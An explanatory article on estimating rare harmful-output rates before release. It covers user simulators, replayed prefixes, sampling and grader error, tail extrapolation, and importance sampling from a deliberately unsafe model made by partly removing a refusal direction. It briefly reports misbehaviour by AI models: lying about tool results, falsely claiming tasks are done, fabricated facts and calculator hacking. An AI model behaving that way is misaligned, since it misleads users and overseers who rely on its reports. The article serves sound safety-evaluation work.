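# Learned user simulators and the estimation of rare harmful-output rates

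## What is a learned user simulator, and what is it asked to estimate?

A learned user simulator is a language model that takes the human side of a conversation with a chatbot. Given the conversation so far, it writes the next message a user might send. Developers make one either by prompting an ordinary language model to act as a user or by training a model on logs of real conversations. When connected to a chatbot, it can produce whole conversations without a human participant.

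Before a company releases a new model, safety evaluators would like to use such conversations to estimate how often it will produce harmful output in ordinary use, such as a reply that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts. A grader, which may be a person or another model following a fixed procedure, labels each reply as harmful or harmless. The harmful-output rate is the share of replies, or of conversations, that the grader labels harmful. This rate can be as low as one in ten thousand or one in a million. Even at one in a million, a service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce 100 harmful ones each day.

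The technique comes from research on spoken dialogue systems, such as services that booked flights or cinema tickets by voice. Researchers wanted these systems to learn by trial and error when to ask a question and when to confirm an answer, but they had far too few recorded dialogues for that. In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical user that chose each action based only on the system's last one (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006, *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*). Such a user could say that it was flying from New York and, one question later, that it was going to New York. Later designs gave the simulated user a fixed goal and a memory. Researchers have since used agenda-based simulators, which hold the user's need and a planned sequence of actions, then neural networks, and then large language models (Bernard, 2024, *Leveraging User Simulation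 to Develop and Evaluate Conversational Information Access Agents*). Validation was already weak in the early work. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues complained in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that researchers rarely tested on real people what their systems had learned from simulated ones.

### The conversation model

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, write a conversation as a sequence $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2$ and so on, where each $u$ is a user message and each $a$ is the chatbot's reply. Let $h_{t-1}$ stand for everything in the conversation before turn $t$. Users send their next message with probability $P(u_t \mid h_{t-1})$, and the chatbot answers with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)$. Multiplying these over all $T$ turns gives the probability of the complete conversation, $\tau$:

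$$\Pr(\tau) = \underbrace{P(u_1)\,\pi(a_1 \mid u_1)}_{\text{turn 1}} \times \underbrace{P(u_2 \mid h_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid h_1, u_2)}_{\text{turn 2}} \times \cdots$$

Suppose that in a two-turn conversation, 2% of users open with a certain question and the model refuses half of them. One in ten of the refused users replies with a particular cover story, and the model gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand of those replies. The probability of this conversation is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one in a million. Nobody can list every possible conversation and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones, so evaluators draw conversations at random and count the harmful ones.

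A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives each conversation so far a probability distribution over replies. The evaluated policy, $\pi_e$, is the model under test. The logging policy, $\pi_b$, is the earlier model whose conversations with real users supplied the logs, and the difference between the two models is the policy change. Evaluators want to estimate the harmful-output rate when $\pi_e$ talks with real users, which is the rate under the true $P$ in the formula. They can run $\pi_e$ as often as they like but cannot run $P$, so a learned user simulator replaces it with an approximation, $P_{\text{sim}}$. The simulator and the evaluated policy then alternate for several turns to continue a conversation, producing a rollout. In the example above, a simulator that produced the cover story half as often as real users do would halve the estimated probability of that conversation, even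 though the model under test had not changed.

The usual measure of the gap between $P$ and $P_{\text{sim}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose that after a refusal 50% of real users rephrase, 40% leave and 10% complain, while 70% of simulated users rephrase, 25% leave and 5% complain. The distance is 0.2, because the probabilities of rephrasing differ by 20 percentage points and no other event has a larger difference.

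The formula assumes that the next user message depends only on the conversation so far, so an evaluator can swap one policy for another without changing $P$. But $P$ describes a particular population of users, and it changes if a release brings in different people or the same people with different tasks.

### Counting replies and counting conversations

If 1,000 conversations have ten replies each and ten of the 10,000 replies are harmful, the rate per reply is 0.1%. The rate per conversation is 1% if the ten harmful replies fall in ten different conversations, but 0.1% if they all fall in one. In general, when every conversation has $T$ replies and the rate per reply is $r$, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply can be anywhere from $r$ to $T$ times $r$, depending on how the harmful replies cluster.

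Published figures are usually rates per reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, estimates that about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns, or roughly one in 1,800, would potentially violate OpenAI's harassment policy before any other safeguard took effect. This rate doesn't show how many users would ever receive such a reply.

The same document reports a test with hostile simulated users, in which 93.7% of GPT-5.5's replies on self-harm were safe, compared with 97.7% of GPT-5.4's. The corresponding unsafe rates, 6.3% and 2.3%, are levels, meaning rates for a single model or group. The difference between them, four percentage points, is a contrast. Because the simulated users were hostile, neither level is a forecast for real traffic.

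Percentage points are a poor way to judge a forecast of how often rare outputs occur. A forecast of 1 in 100,000 against an outcome of 10 in 100,000 misses by only 0.009 percentage points. The multiplicative error is more useful. It is the larger of forecast divided by outcome and outcome divided by forecast, which is 10x here and would also be 10x if the forecast and outcome were swapped.

### Where the user messages come from

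The simplest method reuses messages that real users have already written. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation, but the method does not simulate users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, samples user messages uniformly at random from recent logs. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and discards the rest. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader labels only that reply, which gives a rate per reply. Because the sampling is over messages, a conversation with forty user messages is forty times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. OpenAI announced the method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Replaying real prefixes is the natural baseline for learned simulators because OpenAI's researchers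 have compared its forecasts with rates measured after release.

If traffic stays the same, replay represents user behaviour correctly at the first turn, because no earlier reply could have influenced the user. From the second turn on, the real user was responding to the logging policy's replies. Had the new model replied differently at turn one, the user might never have sent the message at turn two. Williams and colleagues describe their method as a single-turn approximation and accept that it may miss how users and models adapt to each other.

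A prompted simulator can react to the new model. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform for testing how chatbots affect people, uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the user, with a persona, a scenario and a hidden adversarial goal. The simulator starts from an empty history and writes each message based on the conversation so far, for at most six turns. The chatbot under test cannot see the simulator's instructions. The developers chose Sonnet 5 from six candidates after five of their own experts rated the realism of the simulated behaviour in ten scenarios, without knowing which model was which. Such ratings can show that a message looks like something a person would write, but they do not measure how many people would write it, which a rate depends on.

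The remaining option is to train a model on the user's half of real conversations. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue*, using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each conversation, and trained a model to predict each user message from that short summary and the conversation so far. A conversation of $K$ turns gives $K+1$ training examples, because the model also learns to produce a special symbol when the user stops writing. The 343,951 conversations gave just over a million examples. They trained two models, the larger of which is UserLM-8b. They argue that the extra effort is justified because developers train assistants to be cooperative and orderly, which many users are not, and the trained model did better in their own comparisons.

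Both kinds of simulator usually need some instruction about who the user is or what the user wants, which Tennenholtz and colleagues call a control variable, $z$. A simulator with a control variable approximates $P(u_t \mid h_{t-1}, z)$, the behaviour of one type of user, so the evaluator still has to weight each type by its share of real traffic. If a model fails in 5% of conversations with frustrated users, and such users account for one conversation in a thousand, they add 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or one failure per 20,000 conversations. Without those weights, an evaluator can use a set of personas to rank models on the chosen scenarios, but not to estimate the failure rate in deployment.

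### Why anyone wants simulated users

An unreleased model has no traffic of its own. Testing it on live users would generate some, but as Tennenholtz and colleagues point out, such experiments are expensive and expose real people to an unvalidated system. Replay avoids both problems. The case for going beyond replay rests on harms that take several turns to develop.

There is decent evidence that such harms exist. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) observes that in recent cases of harm the first response was rarely the harmful one, and in its experiments a model's safety at the first turn did not reliably predict its later behaviour. The users in those experiments were persistent attackers, so the result is weak evidence of how common late failures are among ordinary people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations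 about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation can make it clear. Replay can handle some of these cases, since a prefix may contain many turns, but it cannot reproduce a gradual move toward harm that the new model starts. For example, the model might agree a little too readily at turn three with a user who then relies on that agreement at turn four.

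OpenAI introduced tests with simulated users for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm ahead of its GPT-5.3 Instant release, and the GPT-5.5 card reports them alongside replay. In that card, replay estimates frequency, while the simulated users put the model under pressure. OpenAI had made a similar distinction for GPT-5.1 between online measurements, which show how prevalent a risk is, and offline tests, which are closer to a worst case. The proposal for a learned user simulator is to use simulated users, instead of replay, to estimate the rate of harmful outputs across many turns.

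In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, which counts against the proposal. The experiments covered only one company's chat product and the misbehaviours it already tracks, which may not include those that develop slowly over a conversation. Still, anyone who recommends full rollouts for ordinary chat traffic has to explain what the additional turns would add.

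### How the estimate can go wrong

| Source of error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably never appears in a run of 1 million | More conversations, or a sample weighted towards risky ones |
| Grader mistakes | The grader marks a permitted translation of hateful text as hate | Checks against careful human labels |
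| Wrong user behaviour | Simulated users accept a refusal that real users would argue with | More logs, and comparison with real users |
| Changed traffic | A new feature brings requests that the logs do not contain | Recent logs, and measurement after release |

Running more simulated conversations helps only with the shortage of samples. Grader mistakes are especially damaging when the true rate is low. If one reply in 100,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, there are about a hundred false alarms for each real case. The translation example comes from OpenAI's investigation of a low GPT-5.5 score on hate. Williams and colleagues list world events, new third-party tools and seasonal habits among the causes of changed traffic. In 2006, Schatzmann and colleagues discussed a related problem called concept drift, in which users tend to change as they keep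 using a system.

Natural variety in user behaviour is different from model uncertainty. Users differ from one another, and the same person may write different things on different days. A good simulator reproduces this natural variety. Model uncertainty is not knowing how users behave because the data are limited. Suppose the logs contain ten users who met a refusal on some medical question, and three of them tried again with a false story. A simulator that has learned from those ten will have 30% of its users lie. Some users lie and others don't, and more logs would not remove that variety. But the 95% confidence interval for the true share of liars runs from about 7% to 65%, and that range is model uncertainty. With 300 liars among 1,000 users, it would shrink to about 27% to 33%. A million rollouts of the simulator that learned from ten users would put the share very close to 30%, with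 a tiny error bar, but would not show whether the true share is 10% or 60%.

Data was scarce in this field from the start. Schatzmann and colleagues mention a research group working with around $10^{87}$ possible dialogue states at a time when a typical corpus held about a thousand annotated dialogues. Chat logs are far larger now, but they still contain few examples of rare behaviour. If the user behaviour that leads to some harm occurs in one conversation in a million, the 343,951 conversations used to train UserLM-8b would contain, on average, about a third of one example.

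## How many samples does a rare rate need?

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ independent replies from a model whose true harmful-output rate per reply is $p$, and counts the harmful ones. The count averages $np$. When $p$ is small, it varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative standard error, which is the typical sampling error as a share of the rate itself:

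$$\text{relative standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Precision depends on how many harmful replies the evaluator expects to see. A hundred give a relative standard error of 10%, and ten give 32%. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes about 10 million samples to collect a hundred. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, put the requirement for such a rate at around a million samples, which is enough if the evaluator accepts a standard error of 32%.

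A run with no harmful replies still gives an upper bound on the harmful-reply rate $p$. The probability of $n$ harmless replies in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the rate. After 100,000 harmless replies, an evaluator can rule out rates above 3 in 100,000 with that confidence, but cannot distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, likewise note that when the probability is far below $1/n$, the estimate from $n$ samples is almost always zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

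| Rate | Samples for a 10% standard error | Clean samples that put the 95% upper bound at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 3 million |

Comparing two rare rates also takes many samples. If an old model's rate is 1 in 100,000 and a new model's is 2 in 100,000, an evaluator needs roughly 2.4 million replies from each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

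All of this assumes independent samples, but replies in the same conversation are not independent. If harmful replies come five to a conversation, a hundred of them amount to only twenty separate events, and the standard error is 22% instead of 10%. Drawing many replies to each prefix causes a similar problem. An evaluator who draws 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prefixes has a million replies, but still has a 90% chance of missing a kind of prefix that makes up one in 10,000 of the traffic.

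### When the grader makes mistakes

Let $s$ be the share of harmful replies that the grader flags and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The total share of flagged replies, $q$, then mixes real cases with false alarms, and solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. Suppose the true rate is 0.01%, the false-positive rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches every harmful reply. In a million replies, the grader correctly flags 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 1,000 others, so roughly nine in ten flags are false. It flags 0.11% of replies in total, and applying the formula to that figure recovers the true rate of 0.01%.

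That works only if the evaluator knows $f$ precisely. If the evaluator assumes $f$ is 0.10% and it is actually 0.11%, the corrected rate is 0.02%, twice the true $p$. If $f$ is actually 0.09%, the corrected rate is zero. To estimate $p$ to within 10%, the evaluator must know $f$ to within 0.001 percentage points, or 1% of $f$. By the standard-error formula, that takes 10,000 observed false alarms, and so about 10 million harmless replies with careful human labels. People could measure $p$ directly to within the same 10% by labelling one million replies without the grader.

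Having people read only the flagged replies takes much less work. In the example, they would read about 1,100 replies per million and confirm 100 as harmful, which removes the false alarms without any estimate of $f$. The count still omits the harmful replies that the grader missed, so the evaluator has to divide it by $s$. An error in $s$ matters less than an error in $f$ because it changes the estimate only in proportion. For example, assuming that $s$ is 90% when it is actually 80% makes the estimate 11% too low.

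$s$ is hard to measure. If the grader misses half of the harmful replies, about 50 of them are among 999,000 unflagged ones. Someone who reads 3,000 unflagged replies at random will probably find no harmful ones, and can then conclude only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are harmful, which is ten times the rate in question. An evaluator can instead measure $s$ on replies written to be harmful, but a grader may detect these more easily than those that occur in real use.

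High agreement between the grader and human labellers is also weak evidence that the estimated rate is accurate. At a rate of 0.01%, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people on 99.99% of replies. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that statistical tests on raw model grades produce too many false findings. For many numeric measures of agreement, the risk was highest where researchers would call the agreement "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people label a small subset and evaluators use the gap between those labels and the model's grades to correct the result for the whole set. One of Arawjo's examples uses 25 human labels for 80 items. At a rate of 0.01%, 25 randomly chosen replies would almost certainly include no harmful ones, so an evaluator would have to oversample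 flagged and borderline replies for labelling and then weight them back to their true share.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

There are two random steps behind a harmful reply: a particular input arrives, and the model then samples one of many possible replies to it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a fixed query $x$ produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Written $e(x)$, it gives the harmful-output rate per reply as an average over inputs:

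$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,e(x)\,]$$

A single reply to a query is either harmful or not, whereas $e(x)$ shows how close the query comes to producing harm even when every reply so far has been safe. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use this to forecast what will happen with far more queries than they test. They estimate $e(x)$ for each evaluation query, keep the ten largest values and convert each to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log e)$. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$:

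$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

To forecast the riskiest of $n$ queries, the method extends the line to a share of $1/n$ and converts the score there back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. The method assumes the Gumbel type, for which the line is straight far enough into the tail.

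Suppose, as a made-up example, that among 1,000 queries the elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ at the top 1% mark and $10^{-4}$ at the top 0.1% mark. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method extrapolates by reducing it by another third for each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast probability is about $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000.

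To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed without generating any replies. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including evaluation sets as small as 100 queries, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The remaining 28% must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

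The quantity in the paper closest to a harmful-output rate is aggregate risk, rather than the risk of the riskiest query. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when each of $n$ queries gets one reply. When it is small, dividing it by $n$ gives the rate per reply. With 1,000 evaluation queries, forecasts of aggregate risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, but not to tell whether a new model produces harmful outputs twice as often as the old one.

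Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the forecasts were also off by 17 percentage points on average, so many of the probabilities must have been large, and this was not a test of very rare outputs.

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users who adapt to the model break this assumption. They also warn that a line fitted to ten data points is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set, and that the set may be too small to reach the tail. If one query in 50,000 is of a different and much more dangerous kind, a sample of 900 will probably contain none, and the slope of the line will not reflect the danger.

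### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Estimating $e(x)$ by brute force is expensive in itself, since a reply that occurs once in 100,000 attempts takes millions of attempts to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with importance sampling. They draw replies from a second model, $q$, which gives harmful replies much more often, and weight each reply by how much less likely the model under test, $\pi_e$, was to write it:

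$$e(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid x)}{q(a_i \mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ is harmful}]$$

Suppose the unsafe model gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and each of these replies is 20,000 times less likely under the model being tested. Out of 500 replies sampled from the unsafe model, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/20,000. Dividing their sum by 500 gives an estimated harmful rate of 1 in 100,000 for the tested model. If the 500 replies had been sampled from the tested model instead, almost certainly none would have been harmful.

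The second model has to be unsafe in the same way as the first. Angell and colleagues find a direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls refusal. Partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less. They then bring the unsafe model closer to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities and by switching to the original after the first few tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. They choose the strength of each adjustment by searching over a tenth of the queries for settings that keep the weights from varying too much.

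Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most likely next token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts. Importance sampling matched the rates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they say that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$.

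The evidence is strongest for the less rare cases. The brute-force comparison used 10,000 replies per question, so it estimates a probability of 0.1% from about ten harmful replies, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%, and a probability of 0.01% from only one. Angell and colleagues left out questions for which brute force found no harmful replies, so their smallest estimates, some below one in a billion, have not been checked against a direct count.

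Importance sampling can also fail undetected. Suppose half of a model's harmful probability lies in replies that the unsafe version writes only once in 100,000 attempts. A run of 500 samples will nearly always miss them, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, and its error bar will look normal. The estimate is unbiased over many runs only because an occasional run includes such a reply and gives it a very large weight.

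Liu and colleagues, who propose a competing method, retested Angell's method and got less impressive results. They gave each method 14,336 samples on a small story-writing model and a single prompt, where toxic stories had a probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The estimates from Angell's method had a standard deviation of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ between runs. By the formula for plain counting, ordinary sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of about $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$, so importance sampling did worse than ordinary sampling in this test.

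The competing method, weighted ensemble sampling, uses only the original model. It pauses generation at intervals, copies partial replies that look likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. The copies split the weight of the reply they came from, so a partial reply with weight 1/1,000 might become four with weight 1/4,000 each. This keeps the final estimate unbiased regardless of which replies are copied. The best version had a standard deviation of $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$, equivalent to using about twice as many plain samples, which is a useful improvement but far smaller than 10 or 20 times.

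Reusing samples after the definition of harm changes can also give a poor estimate. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold on a second prompt and reused the old samples, the true probability rose to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$, but Angell's method estimated only $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$. The unsafe model had mostly written stories that met the old definition and few of the milder ones that now counted. Most versions of the weighted ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of the true probability. An evaluator who revises the grading policy after an importance-sampling run should therefore expect to generate new samples.

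### Searching over inputs and extrapolating activations

Wu and Hilton study the other random step, the arrival of an input. Their models always pick the most likely next token, so the only randomness is in the input, and they estimate how often a random input makes the model output one particular token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and target tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They found these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

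Two of their four methods are forms of importance sampling over inputs. They sample more of the inputs that favour the target token, then correct for this with weights. The other two extrapolate from activations, so they don't need to find an input that triggers the target. The more successful of these, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may trigger the target even if no real one did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

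In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, while the simplest extrapolation was barely better than a constant guess. They remain interested in methods that use activations because finding an input that produces a rare output can be infeasible even when the output's probability is easy to calculate. For example, finding an input that gives a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function is practically impossible, but we can easily calculate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

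The ranking of the methods depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has before a release. They did this partly because many estimates were zero and their scoring rule cannot handle zeros. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the benchmark with a rule that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially deep in the tail. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally, but quadratic logit decomposition won under rules that penalize underestimates heavily. An estimate known to err high may be better for a release decision.

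Their method is one of a family that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The first step is reaching a mild level of the behaviour, the second is reaching a worse level given the mild one, and so on. If the samples within each step were independent, about 5,400 per step, or 32,400 in all, would give a 10% standard error, whereas plain counting needs 100 million. Real samples within a step are copies and small variations of one another, so the saving is smaller. The approach also needs a score that tracks progress towards the harmful output. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies such a chain to prompts and, unlike Angell's method, doesn't need access to the model's internals. *SCARCE* (2026) also builds on this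 approach, and points out that Wu and Hilton's importance sampling needs a newly tuned sampling distribution for every behaviour.

Wu and Hilton's setting is very different from a chatbot's. The tokens in their random inputs are independent, unlike words in a sentence, and a developer worried about a single output token could block it. They suggest that later work could use a separate generative model to produce the inputs, which for a chatbot would be a learned user simulator.

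### From single replies to whole conversations

All the experiments so far concern single replies or single tokens. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the whole field as "still in its infancy". Angell and colleagues do give a formula for conversations, though they have not tested it. A user simulator writes the user's messages, the unsafe model writes the replies, and the weight of a rollout is the product of the weights at each turn:

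$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}{q(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}\right)\mathbf{1}[\text{the conversation is harmful}]\right]$$

The simulator's probabilities cancel out of the weights because the same simulator talks to both models. But the weights multiply across turns. If uneven weights halve the effective number of samples at each turn, then after ten turns 1,000 rollouts hold about as much information as one. Using the unsafe model for only one or two turns would reduce this loss, but the evaluator would then have to guess which turns matter. Evaluators can also use such weights to reuse one model's logged conversations for another model, but the same problem arises.

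Even a perfect version of this method would estimate the rate among simulated users, which may differ from the rate among real ones. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 questions, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, and for one rewording it was 19%. So if a simulator asks for the same things as real users but words them slightly differently, the estimated rate could be badly wrong.

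As with the simulator that learned from ten users, more rollouts narrow the error bar but do not reduce the simulator's own error. An evaluator who thinks the simulator could be wrong by a factor of two gains little from collecting more than about twenty harmful rollouts, since twenty already bring the sampling error down to 22%.

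## How well do replayed real conversations predict rates after release?

An evaluator can calculate a forecast's sampling error in advance, but can find its other errors only by comparing the forecast with what happened after release. OpenAI has published such a comparison for deployment simulation, its method of replaying real prefixes. In it, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the misbehaviour of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each from conversations with its predecessor. All the models were "Thinking" versions, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

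### From logs to a forecast

The researchers sample conversation prefixes from recent traffic and have the new model write the next reply to each. An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix a grader prompt for each category. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for its category. After release, they run the same graders on the model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

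The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, from hate and extremism to replies that feed a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses, and for the second group it could also read the tested model's chain of thought.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, traffic from outside software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts and outcomes both cover only the remaining traffic, so a match between them is no evidence that the forecasts would be accurate for the traffic left out.

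Using the same grader for both rates makes the comparison fair, but it can also make the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose a simulation produces 1 harmful reply in 100,000, the released model produces 5, and the grader wrongly flags 20 harmless replies in 100,000 in both cases. The forecast is then 21 per 100,000 and the measured rate after release is 25, so the forecast appears to be off by 1.2x when it is really off by 5x. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, and they acknowledge that these may be imperfect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that the labels may lack precision, especially for rare behaviours.

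### The GPT-5.4 forecast

GPT-5.4 was the only model for which the researchers registered forecasts before seeing the outcomes. They registered the first forecasts and their planned statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes, which covered days 7 to 21 after release, on 21 April, so the revised forecasts were blind to the outcomes even though the model was already public.

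The researchers compared these forecasts with two simpler ones. The previous-rate baseline assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The other baseline uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Models fail on these far more often than in ordinary traffic, so the researchers had to convert the failure rates on these prompts into rates for ordinary traffic. For each of the nine categories with such prompts, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which is very few points for a fit. When GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 11.4.

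To score a forecast $p$ against the observed share of flagged replies $\hat\theta$, they used the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better:

$$\text{score}(p) = -\left[\hat\theta \log p + (1-\hat\theta)\log(1-p)\right]$$

When rates are small, a forecast of $\rho$ times the observed rate scores worse than a perfect one by about $\hat\theta\,(\rho - 1 - \log\rho)$. This penalty grows with the size of the miss and is proportional to how common the behaviour is. A forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty if the behaviour occurred even once, so the researchers added half a flagged reply to each count before converting it to a forecast.

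| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

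The corrections in the last row concern the baselines. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found that they had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates and entered GPT-5.2's real rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured deployment simulation. It still beat Challenging Prompts after the corrections, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory. It did not beat the previous model's rates by a statistically significant margin at any stage.

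The rates themselves are more informative than the tests. This table gives some of them per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
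| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Deployment simulation did best on lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing what a tool returned. The rate of this behaviour tripled, and the forecast came within 5% of the new rate. The forecasts were too low by 2.5x for fabricated facts and by 21x for calculator hacking, but the error on fabricated facts lowered the score more because they were nine times as common. A few common categories like these heavily affect how the method compares with the baseline, which is the previous model's rates. Excluding fabricated facts would have put deployment simulation ahead of the baseline, while its score would have been much worse without lying about tools. The score gives rare harms little weight, so it is a poor guide for someone interested in them.

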